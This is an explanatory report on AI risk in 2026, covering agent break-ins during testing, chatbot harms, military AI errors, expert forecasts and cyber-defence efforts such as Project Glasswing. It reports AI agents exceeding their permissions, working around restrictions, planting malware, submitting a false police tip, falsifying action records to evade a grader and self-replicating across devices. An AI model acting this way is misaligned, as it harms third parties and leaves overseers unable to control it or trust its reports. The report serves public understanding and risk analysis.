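On July 23 Anthropic began checking its own records and found three break-ins by Claude models during tests, the earliest in April. It later found a fourth. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built the tests in all four cases.

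Anthropic is most concerned about a case in which Mythos 5 put a malicious program into a public software repository. SecurityWeek reports that 15 outside parties installed the program and that the model used it to get into a security company's systems. This was possible because people often install other people's software on trust, a habit that NotPetya's makers had exploited deliberately.

In October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models, some of them on American government websites. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) describes models exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms they shouldn't have and bypassing restrictions on public data. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), the company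 described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and made a false tip, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description". The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

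The false tip went to a spam folder, and PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) reports that a person would have had to check it before any investigator acted on it. The police can't completely block false tips from AI, because a site that accepts anonymous tips from frightened witnesses will also accept them from a machine. They need somebody to read the tips sceptically, which gets harder as the number of false ones grows.

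The Harvard Gazette also named Google and Meta in its account of agents breaking into outside systems in 2026. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Chatbots and people in distress

The most serious allegations about AI's influence on people's beliefs concern private conversations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied in court that Raine had bypassed its safety measures and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a Connecticut man's delusion that his mother was plotting against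 him, before he killed her and himself.

Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot posed as a licensed medical professional, according to KYW Newsradio's *Pa. sues Character.AI, claims chatbot falsely posed as licensed medical professional* (2026).

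Saved conversations can show what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to show that a user who died would have lived without it, because people who are already ill or desperate may be the most likely to spend all night talking to a chatbot.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These are estimates of how many users were in distress, and we can't tell from them how many ChatGPT harmed. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service this popular would have many such users, and it might help some of them. If OpenAI tries new versions of the model on a random sample of users first, it could better estimate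 the harm by comparing users who received a more flattering version with similar users who didn't.

If the allegations are true, loneliness is part of what makes people vulnerable. A friend who is told that the neighbours are sending coded messages will usually disagree, change the subject or call the person's family. A chatbot may go along with the idea for hours, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

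Chatbots can also mistake a true belief for a delusion. City AM's *Why did an AI Chatbot try to convince me Charlie Kirk was* describes how Claude insisted to a columnist that Kirk, an American activist whom a gunman had recently killed, was still alive. When the columnist produced evidence, Claude told him he was having a mental health crisis and should call 999. He knew better, but someone recovering from psychosis who had learned to doubt their own judgement might have believed it.

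KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025) reports that an app in Columbia, Missouri, sent false alerts that a teenager had been shot. The police chief had to issue a statement about automated services that monitor police dispatches.

### A Chinese ship and an Iranian school

During the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, an American military analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a report in the standard format, then sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely and called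 off the operation.

The account comes from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. The Pentagon did not comment, and nobody has said publicly what the chatbot misread, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. If the account is right, the physical harm would have come from commanders trusting a document because it looked like every other intelligence report. Nothing in its format showed that the central claim came from a chatbot. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common rules for catching them.

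On February 28, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 dead, most of them children. A United Nations mission later put the toll at 157. The school had once been inside a military compound, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

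AI's part in the Minab strike is disputed. The US armed forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Officials familiar with an internal Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data and said there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials have also blamed people and outdated data. By October 23 the Pentagon hadn't published the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

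These accounts agree that the military's record of the site was wrong, so they conflict less than they seem to. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but entered them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That mistake had nothing to do with Maven. The accounts differ on whether somebody would have caught it without Maven to trust.

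Without AI, somebody might have noticed that the target in Minab was a school. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the AI system Maven had helped reduce work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had suffered cuts, reviewed the site. The school had its own website. Spending an hour checking each of the first day's 1,000 or so targets would have taken 25 people a 40-hour week. But a rushed staff without AI might also have skipped the checks, or hit fewer targets and still included the school.

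The Minab strike was an accident only in that, according to these accounts, nobody meant to hit a school. The United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate.

### Why accidents are hard to predict or deter

Banks can plan for thieves and embassies for spies because they know what those attackers would want. Philadelphia's police had no such basis for planning, because the model reached their site at random. Agents targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of a clue about a marking program. Small organizations with little worth stealing are also at risk, because an agent pursuing the wrong task doesn't need to make a profit.

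Many copies of an AI can also make the same mistake at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days, but it had already reached people all over the world. That December a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped and blocked junctions because they were asking remote staff for confirmation more often than the staff could answer.

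Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when people take agreement as proof. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises a warning that American intelligence agencies will probably depend on the same underlying models. Suppose five agencies assess a harmless ship, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding it carries weapons. All five would make the mistake only once in 100,000 cases. If they all accept one model's answer, they could all be wrong one time in ten, and the president would still hear that five agencies agreed.

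Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents the way it can prevent attacks. After NotPetya, the United States could charge six Russian officers, but nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. Threatening the AI could even backfire. The agents expected the marking program to disqualify them for cheating, so they tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated.

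The law can still punish a company for carelessness. A nonprofit group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in a case OpenAI calls "completely without merit", and the White House now requires AI companies to notify the victims of such incidents. But penalties work only if somebody discovers the carelessness. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days later, because Anthropic told them. Companies that expect to be sued whenever they disclose an incident may search less thoroughly for incidents.

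### Whether these were only failures of supervision

Some security specialists think people have made too much of the break-ins. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that OpenAI's case was mainly about containment, and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Dubach says in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI". The known damage was small, and the companies had asked these models to hack, switched off some of their usual safeguards and failed to isolate them properly.

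This account fits much of what happened at Anthropic, where the instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic blames poor security, but also the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. SecurityWeek reports that the company believes more recent models behave quite differently. The account is weaker for OpenAI's agents, some of which recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. It doesn't fit the false murder tip well either, since nobody had asked Haiku to hack anything. It hardly applies to chatbots, which talk to the public with their safeguards on. If chatbots caused even a few of the deaths alleged in the lawsuits, those conversations did more irreversible harm than all the known break-ins by agents.

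Poor supervision is also not a very reassuring explanation. OpenAI took about a week to notice its agents' attack, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest break-in, even though they are two of the richest AI companies in the world and were watching their own models on their own computers. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and some of the people who run them won't keep records to check.

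The agents' aim also limited the damage at Hugging Face. They were trying to pass a test, so they looked for information about how OpenAI would mark it. Agents with a different aim might have tried to alter the models that developers around the world download from Hugging Face.

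## What experts, forecasts and crisis exercises say

AI hasn't yet started an epidemic or blacked out a country, so nobody can estimate the chance of such a disaster from past cases. Researchers have asked specialists for probabilities, calculated what attacks might cost and run simulated crises with former officials. Company leaders and investors have also made forecasts, some for dates close enough that the forecasts can be checked.

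### What 272 experts thought likely

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries answered questions about 24 risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds, so they can learn from other people's reasoning without deferring to whoever is most famous. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face, and 214 people completed all of them.

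For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that they take practical, affordable precautions.

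| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI that has dangerous abilities, such as deception, hacking or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| AI spreading false information unintentionally | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

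The best available figure on deliberate manipulation measures expert concern. Saeri and colleagues report that when experts each picked the three risks that worried them most, 22.1% included disinformation, surveillance and influence, and 26.8% included cyberattacks and weapons.

The averages don't show how sharply experts disagreed about how likely catastrophe was, though most expected at least substantial harm.

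Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) made the result sound worse than it is by reporting the top figures as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts were instructed to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a $100 billion loss in which nobody died would count as a catastrophe. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, and by that standard a million deaths are about 100 times as bad as a $100 billion loss.

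The question also didn't require the loss to come from a single event. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. If AI-assisted crime cost $20 billion a year for five years, some experts may have counted the total as a catastrophe.

The study also can't show how much of the 21% is due to AI, because it doesn't compare that figure with the risk in a world without AI. In a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a summary by one of the researchers, a reader asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. If the same experts would have given a 15% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack or weapon in a world without AI, then AI adds only six percentage points.

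Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the experts' estimates for different risks into one probability, because the risks probably aren't independent and one bad cyberattack might count under several headings. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at about 85% only if the risks were independent.

The panel may also have been unusually worried about AI, because people who think it is harmless have less reason to spend three months answering questions about its dangers. Of the 826 people the researchers invited through channels they could track, only 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form.

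### Which parts of society looked most exposed

The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes some of their reasons. Finance attracts fraud and market manipulation, and a bank whose AI fails may also get into trouble with regulators. In national security, an AI failure could set off a wider international crisis. Health care also scored highly on some risks, including loss of privacy and overreliance on AI. Hotels, farms and factories scored lower.

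This ranking is a poor guide to where an attacker could do the most damage. The study put utilities in the same sector as shops, warehouses and transport, so they all share one rating. It also defined exposure partly by how much people or organisations use AI or depend on it. If the experts applied that definition to sectors, a waterworks that uses no AI would look safe, even though a criminal could use AI to break into it from abroad.

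The study also puts cyberattacks and biological weapons in a single risk category, so its results don't show whether experts worried more about digital attacks or physical ones.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The International Monetary Fund was worried about finance, because banks are closely connected and rely on a few cloud companies. Diena.lt's *TVF įspėja apie „neišvengiamas“ DI keliamas grėsmes* reports that the Fund expects poorer countries to suffer disproportionately, since attackers may go where defences are weakest.

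Anadolu reports that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called cybercrime perhaps the most immediate danger from advanced AI, and disinformation another major concern. These judgements fit the record of attacks so far, which have mostly hit computers, though a less immediate danger could still do more harm.

### Forecasts with a deadline

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, explains that Amodei was imagining a more capable version of the swarm of agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that AI agents might be able, six to 12 months from then, to seize control of "the entire internet" by building a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked, remotely controlled devices (quoted in Tom's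 Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). He thought the botnet might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His deadline falls between March and September 2027, but the forecast is about what a swarm could do, so the absence of an attack by then wouldn't prove him wrong. "The entire internet" is also vague. Mirai, a botnet that disrupted major websites in 2016, had about 600,000 devices at its peak, a tiny fraction of those online. A fair test might be whether, by September 12, 2027, an AI-run botnet has controlled 100 million devices for a month despite efforts to shut it down, or a model has done something equivalent on a realistic test network.

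*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that security experts doubted the idea was feasible. According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, their main objections were that the models are too big to move efficiently and that hijacked devices have too little computing power to run them.

Anthropic replied a month later with experiments in which an AI agent combined the computing power of cheap internet-connected devices to run other models, and some models copied themselves across a simplified network. GLM-5.2 and stronger models managed the whole process, though the researchers had removed some security measures. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which are easier to move, could do many of the steps but not reliably all of them. Anthropic said that small models could become capable enough by the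 end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

Researchers can check this forecast much more easily than Amodei's, by giving the best small model available on December 31 the same network. Even if the model succeeds, the threat might develop slowly, because parts of the process could take days on weak hardware, whereas NotPetya did most of its damage at Maersk in seven minutes. The experiments also didn't show an AI spreading through commercial data centres, where it would find far more computing power. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw some "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's account. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because there might be no single place to shut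 such a program down.

Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund, said in November 2026 that it manages money on the basis of a one-in-three chance that an attack will undermine the economy within a year, according to 72news.ru's (2026) summary of an Axios report. It is unclear how severe the attack would have to be, because Dir.bg's summary of the same report describes an attack with serious economic consequences, which is a lower threshold. An attack as costly as NotPetya would probably meet Dir.bg's description but not 72news.ru's.

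Bridgewater has a reason to be accurate because it has money at stake. But a fund may also plan for a disaster it doesn't expect, as people insure their houses against fire, so its one-in-three figure could be a cautious assumption. We won't learn much about the figure from a single year, since Bridgewater thought the most likely outcome was that nothing would happen. We would have good reason to trust its next forecast only if it had made 30 like this one and about ten had come true.

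For the same report, Axios interviewed more than 50 people from government, business, AI and cybersecurity. They expected disruption to become as common as bad weather in 2027, but didn't think a large catastrophe was inevitable. According to Inc. Russia, they thought it would probably take a national government to black out a whole region, and that America's thousands of separate power companies might confine the damage to one region. But a government may already have the access it needs. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has been inside American water, energy and transport networks for more than five years, according to 72news.ru.

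Forecasts can also change as people repeat them. The Tom's Hardware article says Evan Hubinger, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic, gave a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. But in the post it quotes, Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which means by about 2036.

### Forecasters with a track record

Superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, tend to think disasters less likely than specialists do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which both groups estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. The superforecasters said 0.01% and the specialists 0.35%.

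These figures don't contradict the 21% in the Delphi study, because the tournament's question set a much higher threshold, a tenth of humanity (800 million people), and ignored financial losses. But the gap between the two groups is evidence that superforecasters would have given lower figures in the Delphi study too. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, so an estimate of about 2% would count as agreeing with their 21%.

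Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics, and their record on AI is worse. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6%. Two companies' models did it in July 2025. People who underestimate how fast AI is improving may also underestimate how soon it becomes dangerous, though one surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster.

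In 2025 the same institute also asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics, deliberate or accidental, that kill more than 100,000 people. The typical specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the panel didn't expect an AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute then found that OpenAI's o3 apparently already had.

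Taken literally, the specialists' answers now imply a risk of 1.5% a year, or about 7% over five years. But they answered before Hong and colleagues' trial, in which o3 and other models made no significant difference on the main measure. The written test was probably a less reliable sign of danger than the panel assumed, and some members might now give a lower figure.

### Breaking a forecast into parts

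A single estimate of the probability of a disaster gives little idea of how someone reached it. A quantitative risk model splits the question into parts, usually the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Multiplying these parts gives the expected damage per year.

Suppose 200 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 300, doubles the attempts each one makes and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $900 million, although none of the three factors more than doubled.

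CSIS's *Who Pays?* cites Anthropic's claim that large technology companies using Mythos found zero-days five to ten times as fast as before. Faster discovery may have little effect on total losses from cyberattacks, because attackers never use many of the flaws and many attacks cost little. But one flaw in widely used software can cost billions of dollars, so an average based on ordinary years may leave out most of the risk.

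In 2025 Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI published a model of this kind for biological attacks by people working alone. He estimated that if an AI enabled 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1%. This would mean about 12,000 extra deaths a year on average, but most years would have none and each epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people.

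The estimate depends on the share of those graduates the AI enables. If that share were 1% instead of 10%, with the rest of the model unchanged, the extra deaths would fall to roughly 1,200 a year. Laboratory trials like Hong and colleagues' can help to estimate that share more precisely. There is much less evidence about how many people would try. Known attempts are rare, as Bleek's count shows, but an AI that made such attacks easier might tempt people who had never considered one.

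Errors in the inputs also multiply, so if each of four inputs could be twice or half its true value, the answer could be 16 times too high or too low. Righetti's 1% is close to the institute's 1.5%, but the similarity is weak confirmation because the two figures describe different events and both rely on the judgement of a fairly small group of specialists.

### Rehearsing a crisis

In a crisis exercise, researchers present participants with a disaster and observe how they respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour session, participants played senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

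Participants in one crisis exercise first learned of a massive cyberattack that the government couldn't trace. A week later in the scenario, investigators traced it to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through the world's computers for no known reason and had taken over robots, drones and the control systems for water and power.

Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed the attack on China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Retaliating against China, for example, would not stop a rogue AI, and could start a war while the attacked country's computers were failing. The difficulty of identifying the attacker is realistic, since Hugging Face announced the attack on it apparently before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

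The participants also wanted a plan for finding and shutting down the infected machines, and thought the United States didn't have one. They wanted secure communications and backup systems for essential services, because the normal ones might be compromised. The government would need experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI within days, but most of them work for AI companies. It would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

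Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran another scenario seven times with players who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers. In the scenario, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, a Chinese propaganda campaign exploited Americans' anger about AI taking jobs and their fears about its safety. The campaign ended in physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

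They concluded that the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, so it didn't have to be convincing. This fits the petition experiments, in which AI mainly moved people who already agreed with the cause. However, RAND's designers had written the unrest into the scenario, and no members of the public took part. The games therefore show why experienced people would expect such a campaign to succeed, but they are weaker evidence than a real campaign that succeeded.

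Players also struggled to tell protest from foreign interference, and to decide who was responsible quickly enough to respond. They worried that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the AI systems involved.

When group after group asks for the same missing plan, the government has good reason to write one, even if the scenario is unlikely. A secret plan might exist, but it would be of little use to officials who had never heard of it. The number of times RAND runs the exercise isn't evidence of how likely a rogue AI attack is, just as its researchers' failure to rule out human extinction in an earlier study didn't make extinction likely.

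The Belfer Center's study of AI-enabled terrorism uses a related method, the pre-mortem. Its researchers imagined that a major attack had already happened and asked what had probably gone wrong. They concluded that the attacker would most likely have used an open-weight model, or a closed one with poor safeguards. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that Hugging Face already hosts about 15,000 models that people have altered to stop them from refusing harmful requests.

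Casper is more confident about the danger from hacking than from biological or chemical weapons, because there is less public research on those weapons and no major AI-enabled attack has happened. He mentions a case in India in which plotters asked AI models about poisons such as ricin, but says nobody knows how much help a determined user could get.

He also thinks that "something's eventually going to happen", with credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. The first part has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong, and a credible risk may never lead to harm. His most useful forecast is the more modest one that an open-weight model may match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Anyone with the right tests will be able to check it.

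## Which defences have been tested and how they performed

If Casper is right, by Christmas anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as Mythos 5. Defenders could use the few weeks before then to find and fix as many flaws as possible. But attackers can search for flaws with the same tools, so faster searching doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

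Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding zero-days. They concluded that the extra effort favours attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so attackers know several that defenders have missed. Once defenders have found nearly all the flaws, attackers rarely find one that defenders don't know about.

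Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an attacker and the defenders each find the same number at random, and the defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it. If each side finds 10, the defenders will on average have fixed one of the attacker's 10, leaving nine usable. The attacker has 25 usable flaws if each side finds 50, and nine again if each finds 90. In general, an attacker who has found A of the N flaws can use an average of A × (N − D) / N of them, where D is the number the defenders have found.

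Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out patching delays, but they are easy to add. If users have installed fixes for a share p of the flaws defenders have found, the attacker can use A × (N − pD) / N of the flaws.

| Flaws each side has found | Usable flaws if users install every fix at once | If they have installed half | If they have installed one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
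| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 79.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 87.5 |

With instant patching, the attacker's total peaks at 25 and then falls to zero. If users install only half the fixes, it keeps rising until both sides have found everything. Extra searching by both sides eventually helps defenders only if users install more than half the fixes.

Programmers also keep adding new flaws, which makes it harder for defenders to find nearly all of them. But Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which favours defenders. If both sides found the same 50 flaws and users installed half the fixes, the attacker would have 25 usable flaws instead of 37.5. The overlap helps much less when users are slow to patch. If they installed only one fix in eight, the attacker would have about 44 usable flaws instead of 47.

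Later models also suggest that repair speed matters. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender who can pay for faster repairs as well as better searching can deter an attacker at a cost of 2.58 units, compared with 3.40 when repair speed is fixed. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about investment, because in its model each addition to the defences gives the attacker more to gain by undermining them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only organisations that invest in defence, so an attacker can still use every flaw they find in the systems of a clinic that does nothing.

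Some physical defences may never reach the stage at which more investment helps. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average one missile in 10 gets through, so 10 get through if both sides fire 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors at once to avoid this. They think defensive drones might be able to do so against a swarm of attacking drones, but aren't sure.

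### Project Glasswing's backlog

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is a large practical test of whether defenders can find flaws before attackers do. About 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Anthropic didn't say what share they had fixed, but some fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox.

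Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early totals for these projects, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
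| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled to about one in eight (as in the last column of the 100-flaw example), but the number without a patch tripled. Many users won't have installed the available patches yet.

The delay comes mainly from a shortage of people. Somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Businesses fixing their own code did much better, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7.

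Some security specialists think Anthropic has oversold Project Glasswing. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticises Anthropic for withholding details and expecting outsiders to trust it. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. But the ledger is probably incomplete, because Anthropic's dashboard total rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, and Garrity also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic.

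Garrity's evidence about the quality of the reports is stronger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings of the same flaws and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the maintainer of curl examined 34 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Checking false reports takes time that volunteers could have spent fixing real flaws.

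Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. This could mean that the flaws weren't very useful to attackers, as Garrity believes, or that defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time. The ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates, more than a fifth of its entries. This suggests that people searching with similar tools often find the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe thought they might.

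According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company currently gives software makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, but will usually allow 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027. The shorter deadline puts more pressure on slow software makers, but it also gives attackers earlier notice of any flaw not fixed in time.

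### Letting AI write the fixes

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, to see whether AI could fix flaws as well as find them. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

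The systems stayed in use after the contest. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 real flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. The teams had less success signing up the companies that run infrastructure. Theori, which came third, had agreements with fewer than five. Some of the other companies didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and some wanted help but couldn't get permission.

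### Why hospitals and utilities patch slowly

A patch written in 45 minutes can take a year to install. ARPA-H, the American health research funding agency, says good suppliers patch consumer products in days or weeks, while health care technology can take more than a year to patch at scale. Hospitals have huge numbers of connected devices and few people to maintain them, and they can't use a scanner on patients while somebody is testing its software. ARPA-H is paying for tools that it hopes will let hospitals secure equipment "in days instead of months" (ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*).

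Hospitals fix security flaws about as quickly as other organisations do. The security company Bitsight found in 2024 that the median organisation took 174 days to fix flaws that attackers were already known to be exploiting, according to The Record. Technology companies took 93 days to fix the most severe of these, and health care was about average (Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*).

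There is less evidence about utilities. Tenable, another security company, found that energy companies and utilities were among the slowest to fix a flaw in Cisco equipment that spies had exploited. American federal agencies had seven days to fix it. One flaw is a small sample, but utilities have the same difficulty as hospitals, because they can't easily switch off a control system to update it.

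These delays matter more now because flaws are being reported faster. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported worldwide in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) cites a Verizon report which found that attackers most often got into victims' systems by exploiting flaws, which accounted for 31% of data breaches.

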